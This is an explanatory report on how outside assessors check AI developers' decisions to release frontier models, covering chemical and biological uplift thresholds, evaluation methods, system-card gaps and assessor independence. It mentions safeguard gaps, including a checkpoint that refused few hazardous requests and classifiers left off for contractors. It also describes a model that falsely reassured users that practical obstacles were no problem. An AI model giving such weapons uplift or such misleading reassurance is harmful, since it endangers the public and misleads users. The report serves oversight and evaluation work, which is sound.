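# Third-party assessment of frontier AI models for chemical and biological weapons uplift before release

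## Chemical and biological uplift, release decisions and outside assessment

In a third-party assessment for chemical and biological weapons uplift, an outside organisation (the assessor) checks an AI company's decision to release a new model. Before release, the company that trained the model (the developer) has to decide whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and, if so, whether the protections around it are good enough. The assessor checks this decision by testing the model or reviewing the developer's evidence. The practice concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models.

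Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, says that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Developers know their systems best, but they face launch deadlines and competition, and they choose which results to publish. An outside assessor, who has no product to release, offers a second opinion.

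### What uplift means

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they already have. In a threat intelligence report on all kinds of misuse, Anthropic (2026) described uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it.

The comparison matters because most knowledge of biology and chemistry is already public. A model that can recite a virology textbook adds nothing for a reader who owns the book and understands it, even if the model scores highly in exams, but it may add a good deal for someone who cannot follow the book and has no colleague to ask. Uplift therefore depends on the user, the task and the other help available, as well as on the model. The scale that Anthropic gave its expert reviewers includes this comparison. It runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights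 that few experts could supply.

Measuring uplift properly requires observing performance both with and without the model, but the observation without it is often missing. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs worked with language model specialists to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating judged the task impossible without the model, but this was an informed guess, since they did not see the task attempted without it.

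### The thresholds

No developer can measure uplift with a single number, so each sets capability thresholds in advance. A threshold describes a model that would be too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Anthropic publishes its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have a lower threshold, about what a model could do for people with little training, and an upper one, about new weapons and scarce expertise.

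The descriptions of CB-1 and CB-2 below follow the Mythos 5.1 system card. The description of High is the short form that OpenAI used in 2025 for its ChatGPT agent product, and the description of Critical follows the April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would enable | Developer's latest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, known chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past it |
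| High (OpenAI) | A novice | Creating severe biological harm | OpenAI judges GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol past it |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | Anthropic judges Mythos 5.1 short of it |
| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or nobody at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment with no human involved | OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol at High, below it |

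The lower thresholds no longer distinguish between flagship models. Anthropic treated both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family High, including the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both of those models also meet the High threshold.

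Developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold without being sure that it has. When OpenAI first applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and that it was acting as a precaution. Anthropic likewise finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and assumes that it does. Once a developer has made that assumption, the main remaining dispute about the lower threshold is whether the safeguards hold.

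At the upper threshold, the dispute is still about capability. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical label in biology, but was not sure. The wording of CB-2 has also changed. An earlier version, reproduced in the notes in *CB Threat Models*, defined the threshold in terms of damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

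### From checkpoint to release

A release decision begins with tests of a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Training continues during testing, so a developer usually tests several checkpoints and bases its final judgment on the release candidate. Developers also keep versions without the usual refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 generally worked with an earlier checkpoint that lacked these refusals.

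An assessor can test the model at this point if the developer grants access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. Findings from a checkpoint apply to the released model only to the extent that the two are similar.

Next come the capability tests, which yield four kinds of evidence:

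- Question benchmarks are fixed sets of hard questions with known answers, so that a model's score can stand beside an expert's. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, and graders or software then score the result. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them.
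- Expert red-teaming puts specialists into open-ended sessions with the model and asks them how much it would help an attacker. Their ratings can be far apart: two chemistry experts put Mythos 5.1 on a level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0 out of 4.
- Uplift trials set the same task to people who have the model and people who do not, and compare how often each group succeeds. A trial might ask novices to work through a harmless simulation of the main steps of an attack.

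The methods further down that list require far more resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of testing practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes automated tests as quick but limited in insight, and red-teaming and trials as needing people and more time but able to give more realistic evidence of risk. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the result. An assessor can add its own tests at this stage, and can also comment earlier on the design of the developer's tests, while there is time to change them.

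The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways a developer can use the results to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The simplest is to show that the new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is not weaker, the developer can identify a skill the attack depends on, such as practical laboratory technique, and show that the model does not provide it. Failing that, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure whether people with the model do better than people without it.

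The verdict often depends on expert judgment. Anthropic held that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because its novel ideas were weak, its strategic judgment and technical calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that only someone with real expertise would catch. A score can't determine whether such weaknesses are enough to stop a well-funded team, but an outside assessor can examine that question if the developer shares enough of the relevant evidence.

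The verdict determines which safeguards the developer applies. Model-level safeguards are refusals and redirections that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and consist of monitoring, access controls, and classifiers that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. For models it treats as past CB-1, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, access controls for customers exempt from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, rapid response when someone finds one, and security against theft of the model.

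An outside assessor can prompt changes to a model before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. On one hazardous test, an early variant with the biological classifiers off had refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Variants with full production safeguards had refused the test requests throughout, so the update repaired a second layer of protection. This layer matters when an attacker gets past the classifiers or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

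In the last steps, the developer releases the model and publishes a system card with it, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests relevant to High and to Critical biological capability, and it appeared on the day of the release. Anyone who relies on public documents therefore starts work after the developer has decided to release the model.

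Developers can release a model in stages and vary access and safeguards by user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, with general availability to follow in the coming weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. With the next version, it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone under tight biological safeguards, and offered the same model under looser safeguards, as Mythos 5.1, only to vetted users. An assessor therefore has to know which version a verdict covers, since safeguards that are adequate for one may be absent from the other.

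### System cards and risk reports

A system card covers one release, while a risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose as a whole. Anthropic publishes both, on separate schedules. Its risk reports cover every model it has at the time and explain how capabilities, threat models (accounts of who might attack and how) and safeguards fit together. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on sabotage by AI systems that sets out a threat model and then goes through the argument claim by claim.

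Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that described its models and practices as of 15 July. The Mythos 5.1 system card followed on 1 September and explained what the new model changed. It referred readers to the August report for the reasons why the remaining CB-1 risk was low but not negligible. The card itself contains the test results and a list of safeguards, but not the full argument that the safeguards are enough.

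A risk report can also cover matters not tied to a single release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. It also disclosed an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release and that would therefore never get the usual card. The weakness of a periodic report is that a model can come out weeks after its cutoff date.

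### Three jobs for an assessor

"Outside assessment" can mean quite different kinds of work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests or add new ones, check the developer's reasoning without using the model, or judge for itself how much risk the release poses.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Third-Party Assessments*, which identifies three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. Robustness means examining the same safety claims by methods the assessor chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

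Testing falls under all three functions. Repeating a developer's test is confirmation, which the Frontier Model Forum considers most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. SecureBio's benchmarks, which it runs using its own methods, count as robustness work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes work closer to supplementation, in which the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms, and OpenAI reported the exercise in its system card. Only some of this outside testing checks whether the developer's claims are true.

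Outside assessors can also confirm a verdict by checking the reasoning behind it. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls methodology review, they ask whether a test measures what it should. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may test general microbiology and be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. In holistic review, they follow the argument from the evidence to the decision, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this kind of work on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating research, using some non-public material. The same method would work for a verdict on chemical and biological uplift.

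None of the three functions exactly covers an independent verdict on risk. Holistic review comes closest, but it assesses the developer's argument, and a poor argument can have a true conclusion. To reach its own verdict, an assessor needs test results it trusts, knowledge of how the safeguards actually run, and its own view of who might attack and what stops them now. SecureBio's main findings on GPT-6.2 Astra were that biological capability had not made a distinct jump and that one layer of refusals had a gap, which OpenAI then closed. Both findings are useful before a release, but neither establishes whether the model falls short of Critical or how much risk remains once the safeguards are on.

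## Checking a developer's verdict from public documents alone

A reader with no special access can check a good part of a release decision using the system card, the cards for earlier models, the public version of the latest risk report and the policy that defines the thresholds. Anthropic's verdict of 1 September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is a good example because the judgment was close and the card gives enough detail for a reader to dispute it.

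### Whether the evidence fits the verdict

CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has two automated tests of skills such a team would need, both developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. In the RNA test, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, then predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile of this group on design and the 90th on prediction. In the capsid test, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1, by reasoning alone, did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model.

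Neither automated test gives a reason to think that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic describes both as early indicators, meaning that a model with CB-2 capabilities should do well on them, but so could a model without those capabilities. The verdict therefore depends on what people observed when they worked with the model.

Some of those observations point towards CB-2. In the crop disease exercise, teams with a plant disease specialist scored only slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. That is close to the substitution CB-2 describes, although only five teams took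 part and the task was defensive.

The red-teaming results suggest less uplift. The biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert in either field gave it a 4. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and numerical estimates that were guesses. Unless challenged, the model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem. Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to plan an attack with the model's help, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

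These failures are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than any of the scores. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, so a team without an expert would still need one. On the public evidence, Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but the margin may be thin. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the threshold, and it describes Mythos 5.1 as modestly more capable.

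### Which version the experts tested

Much of the evidence about the model's weaknesses comes from the earlier checkpoint without refusals, where Anthropic suspects they are somewhat more pronounced. Anthropic says it readily found similar weaknesses in the released model, but that the difference between the two versions modestly lowers its confidence.

If the test version had worse judgment than the released one, the red-teaming made the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic could have shown how large this effect was by having the same experts rate both versions on the same tasks, but the card includes no such comparison.

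The card also contradicts itself on this point. In its summary of findings, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final version of the model, but two pages later it explains that several scores come from the earlier checkpoint. The more detailed passage is presumably correct, so someone who read only the summary would wrongly believe that every score came from the final model.

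### What changed since earlier cards

Earlier cards show what a developer was once willing to publish. In April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that more than a dozen experts had red-teamed the model in biology and two in chemistry. It also published the threshold at which it would treat their ratings as a meaningful signal of plausible CB-2 capability, which was at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, giving the model the top uplift rating of 4.

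The September card lists three chemistry experts but doesn't give the size of the biology panel or include any such rule. The two panels together may have had fewer than ten members, which is a small number given how much of the verdict depends on them.

The April card also reported a controlled trial. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, so a reader could see both the size of the effect and how far the result was from that threshold. In September, Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods and cited them in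 its conclusions, but the results section has no figures from a trial with a comparison group.

One of the CB-1 tests concerns the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. In June, Anthropic's "high concern" level required a model to defeat every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it required a model to meet every grading criterion for all ten pathogens, with every method. Anthropic did not point out the change, so a reader who compared only the verdicts on this test would miss it. The change makes no practical difference to this release, since Anthropic already treats the model as past CB-1 and plans to retire the test.

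The September card used the same two automated CB-2 tests as the June card, the capsid test and the RNA test, which was new in April. The capsid test now does little to distinguish one model from the next, because every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward has beaten its reference score. On the RNA test, the best human participant's score is the only mark that no model's average has passed. A developer that needs to detect when a model crosses CB-2 will want harder tests, preferably ones aimed at the steps that would stop a real attacker.

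### Who else checked the verdict

The card also shows which outsiders took part and what they did. METR tested Mythos 5.1 for the risk that AI could automate AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own. The chemical and biological section includes no outside organisation's view of whether Anthropic's verdict is right, though outsiders did contribute expertise to the assessment. Dyno graded the answers to its tests, Frontier Design Group helped run the crop disease exercise, and outside specialists sat on the red-teaming panels. SecureBio designed some of the benchmarks, but Anthropic ran them.

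Unpublished external evaluations may exist. Anthropic writes in general terms that external evaluators contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions. However, one likely evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, apparently did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

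The August risk report did not fill the gap either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request an external review of the report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so.

### Working through one test budget

A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Testers use the term "elicitation" for efforts to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. Readers can check part of this for the RNA test because Anthropic published the limits for both the human participants and the model. The participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, access to a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing) and up to one million tokens, the word fragments that language models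 read and write.

One way to compare these limits is by cost. A million tokens of Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, cost $50. If a suitable specialist costs $150 to $250 an hour, a human attempt of two to three hours costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the model's tokens.

GPU time and tools add to the model's cost, but Anthropic does not say by how much. The table shows how much the ratio changes under illustrative prices.

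| Assumption about the model's attempt | Cost of the attempt | Cost of the human attempt, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One million tokens at $50, nothing else | $50 | 6 to 15 |
| The same tokens, plus two hours of GPU time at $5 an hour | $60 | 5 to 12.5 |
| The same tokens, plus $100 for GPU time and tools | $150 | 2 to 5 |
| Tokens at an average of $20 per million, nothing else | $20 | 15 to 37.5 |

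A modest GPU bill would hardly change the range, since extra costs would have to reach $100, or $50 for each hour of tool use, to bring the bottom down to 2. The last row accounts for the lower price developers charge when a model rereads its own earlier text, which it does a lot during a long task. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions that Anthropic had just cut this price. If the allowance counts reread text, the model's attempt may have cost well under $50. The participants' own computing costs, which the card also omits, would widen the gap further.

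Equal spending may not be the right basis for comparing the model with people. It shows which can get a given result for less money, which matters to an employer. But the well-resourced team in CB-2 would not stop at $50, or at $750, if more computing would get it a better design. For this threat, the useful figure is the best score the model can reach on a budget the attacker could plausibly afford. A comparison with people who had only an afternoon does not measure that, and it would be unfair to them if the model had a week.

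Anthropic ran each model eight times and applied its marks to the average. A team that could recognise its best attempt, for example by checking the predictions against measurements it had held back, could get a better result than the average suggests. One of the Mythos 5.1 attempts beat the best human participant at prediction. Eight attempts at $50 each cost $400, which is within the cost range for a single human attempt.

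Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the model's scores at several token limits, perhaps a quarter of a million, one million, four million and sixteen million. If the scores levelled off well before one million, the allowance was ample and the price comparison would no longer matter. If they were still rising at one million, the published score would be a minimum, and the rate of increase would roughly indicate how much a larger allowance could raise it. The results would also show whether more computing takes the average past the best human score, Anthropic's own higher threshold for the test. Even publishing only the share of attempts that ran out of tokens or time would help, since a limit that no attempt reached did not restrict the model.

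The card does include one condition with a larger budget, in which Anthropic gave the models 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But each model also received eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and instructions to improve on them. The gain could come from the extra computing, the examples or both, so this result can't replace the curve.

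A higher RNA score alone probably wouldn't change the verdict, because Anthropic already accepts that the model matches top performers on this kind of task. Poor elicitation would matter more in the red-teaming, which provides the evidence against CB-2. Anthropic writes that better prompts and supporting software partly fix the model's failures, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort. It also thinks experienced researchers have difficulty getting the most out of the model. These two statements are in tension, and the card has no results that would let a reader judge how much effort went into elicitation.

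### A checklist for the reader

A list of what a card should contain makes this kind of reading quicker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides one, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with questions in six groups. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can do well if the developer describes it fully.

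The table below puts the main STREAM questions to the RNA test in the Mythos 5.1 card.

| What to ask | What the card gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance: which threat does the test bear on, and what result would settle the matter? | The link to weapons design, and two marks for notable capability | An example question, and any result that would rule CB-2 in or out |
| Construction and grading: how many items are there, and who scores them? | The task, both scoring measures and the outside grader | The number of sequences in the test |
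| Elicitation: which version did the developer test, and with what help? | The final version, with its time limit, token limit and tools | The prompts, the GPU type and how often attempts hit a limit |
| Performance: how many runs were there, and how much did they vary? | Eight attempts per model, with averages, ranges and a plot of the attempts that reached the human median | Scores at different budgets with everything else held fixed |
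| Baseline: how do people do on the same task? | 57 skilled participants, with percentiles and a time limit | The tools that the participants used |
| Interpretation: how does the result lead to the verdict? | The reasons for the verdict, and the weaknesses behind it | The evidence that would have reversed it, and the time staff had to study the results before release |

Some of the missing details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement. Readers would then know, for example, that someone outside the company had seen the prompts and found the elicitation reasonable.

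The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, while the Mythos 5.1 verdict depends mostly on red-teaming, so a reader has to add to STREAM's list of what to report. For a panel of experts, the card should say how many there were, what fields they work in, how the developer chose them, how long each spent with the model, which version they used and how much their ratings differed. For a trial, it should also give the size of each group and the tools that the comparison group had.

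### Whether reporting has improved

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, and all three then resolved the differences between the scores. They also sent the results to the companies for comment.

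Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and none met the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. No single report met all 16 criteria for any one test. The best-described test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 at least in part, and the best-described test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

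Several of the omissions changed what a reader would think of the model. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored them on three tests and was within the plausible margin of error on the other three. For one of these tests, though, the experts had faced a harder format than the model.

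The o3 report shows how much the format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden an improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was not yet published, but it could have warned readers that its chosen format might not show a difference between the two models.

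Anthropic's 2026 cards are better in several of these respects. The Claude 4 report described one private test of 33 questions so briefly that a reader could not tell whether it measured recall or planning. The Mythos 5.1 card explains the automated CB-2 tests step by step and shows results from individual attempts as well as averages. Anthropic also disclosed that it had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test and gave scores for two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59), so small differences on this test mean little.

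The three items that nobody supplied in 2025 are still mostly absent. The April rule about expert ratings came close to stating what would change Anthropic's mind, but the September card does not repeat it. The April card was also more informative about the human evidence, on which the verdict now depends. Reporting on automated tests has become more detailed, although those tests are now less important.

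More detail also does not let outsiders repeat the work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal testing software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service does not offer. Simula found similar limits in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

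### What the documents leave open

A careful reader can establish that the Mythos 5.1 verdict is plausible, that it depends on a small amount of human judgment and that no outside organisation has published a check of it. The reader cannot get much further without transcripts, full ratings and somebody at the company to answer questions, which is the kind of access SecureBio had when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The main open questions about Mythos 5.1 are these:

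- How many biology experts rated the model, and did any of them, or any of Anthropic's staff, disagree with the verdict?
- How much better does the released version do than the checkpoint that the red-teamers used?
- Did the RNA attempts run out of tokens or time, and what happens to the score with a larger budget?
- What combination of results would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2?
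- Did external evaluators examine chemical and biological risk before the launch, and what did they tell Anthropic?
- How often do the safeguards against CB-1 misuse fail? Anthropic redacted parts of the August risk report, which makes the case for them.

Anthropic can probably answer most of these questions, but not the more basic one of whether the biological designs its models produce would work. In June, it wrote that it could not put the designs from its pre-launch evaluations of Mythos 5 to a practical test, so even a reviewer with every file would have to rely on expert opinion about them.

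## Choosing an assessor and agreeing the terms

The verdict on a model like Mythos 5.1 depends on expert opinion, so a useful outside assessment needs good experts who are free to report what they find. Developers have few candidates because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, people with both deep knowledge of a field such as biology and skill in eliciting a model's abilities are still scarce.

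### Kinds of assessor

Most candidates are government bodies, commercial contractors or specialist nonprofits such as SecureBio. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The contractors include the consultancies Deloitte and Accenture, and Signature Science, a scientific services firm.

| | Specialist nonprofits | Contractors | Government bodies |
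|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Biosecurity and model testing in one team | Varies by firm | Can call on the state's own weapons specialists |
| Independence | May take the developer's fees, and always need its cooperation | The developer is the client, and may do other business with the firm | Do not need the developer's money, but answer to politicians |
| Classified or hazardous information | Can keep hazardous tests private, but seldom have classified evidence | Depends on the firm's cleared staff | Best placed to hold both |
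| Freedom to publish | Can publish their own reports, with agreed redactions | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the government allows |

A contractor's other business can compromise it as an assessor, and Accenture is an example. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced on 18 September that staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. They would red-team models and test safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

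On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators inside an AI company to have no other significant commercial business with that company. Accenture appears to fail that condition. The conflict matters little if Accenture finds a way around a safeguard, because Anthropic can confirm the finding by repeating the attack. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so its opinion that a model is safe enough to sell deserves less weight.

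Anthropic agrees that the funding arrangement is not ideal. Stanciuc reported its view that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members supplying the first money. Assessors would then not depend financially on the company they were assessing, but they would still depend on the industry, so someone other than the developers would have to decide who receives the money.

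Nonprofit assessors also have financial and personal ties. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Much of the money comes from donors worried about existential risk. These ties make it more likely that several assessors share the same assumptions, though they don't show that any particular finding was wrong. They may also influence assessors in opposite directions, since a donor who fears catastrophe has no obvious reason to want a lenient report.

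### Government testing in chemistry and biology

The British and American bodies have examined what models can do in biology and whether their safeguards hold. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports that included biology results. In 2025 OpenAI described how the UK institute had tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

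It is now harder to establish what government institutes do for each release. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, but that doesn't show that it tested the model's chemical or biological capabilities. A government assessor is especially useful when the correct answer to a question is classified, because only people with clearance can write the question or grade the answer. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may lack both the data and the expertise for such work. Classification also limits what the government can publish afterwards.

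The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, according to a summary on the website of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Withholding these details is meant to prevent misuse and keep test material out of training data. Readers could then compare institutes' methods. For a release decision, they would also need to know whether the institute agrees with the developer's verdict, which it could say in one sentence without revealing anything dangerous.

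Governments have their own interests in a release. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its models on 12 June 2026 and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It criticised the officials' decisions as ad hoc and mostly unilateral. No nonprofit could have compelled a withdrawal, but a public assessor works for politicians who may want a particular answer. CAISI may also come to license private assessors, under a draft federal bill described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

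### Funding, method and write-up

A developer and its assessor should agree the terms before anyone sees a result. They can start from AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 includes a checklist for the assessor to complete. SecureBio helped write the standard, and in mid-2026 it published an account of how it applies it, with further rules of its own.

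SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on the results. It asks some companies to cover its costs, works for others without payment, and discloses which arrangement applied. It also gives developers no organisational or financial control over its research. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer can still choose a different assessor for the next model.

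SecureBio decides on the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, but only when it considers this appropriate. Publishing separately means readers don't have to rely on the developer's account of SecureBio's findings, but when SecureBio publishes nothing, they can't tell why. Committing to publish at least a short statement, whatever the findings, would remove that doubt.

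The two sides should also agree on what the finding will cover. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that it state which model version, uses and safeguards it applies to, and what the assessor did not examine.

AEF-1 is weaker on conflicts of interest among the assessor's staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question misses people who have just left the company, have recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. In METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's report disclosed the talks, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question.

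Medicine and science have stricter rules that an assessor could copy. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites rules from two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A biosecurity assessor could similarly let a specialist with ties to the developer explain a result, but leave the verdict to colleagues.

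AEF-1 also bars the company being assessed from controlling the assessor, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026 and which had received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The investment doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a competitor may gain from a harsh verdict on a developer's model.

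### Keeping the questions private

A developer that trains on an assessor's questions can raise the score without making the model more capable. It can also train the model to refuse those particular requests, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. SecureBio bars companies from training on any part of its tests. It withholds the answers to its private tests and reports only summary scores, so a developer can't identify individual tasks and improve the model on them.

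To detect leaks, it also puts canary strings (distinctive pieces of text that would reveal a copy) in its test files and keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no one. It regularly compares models' scores on the holdout set with their scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen them before.

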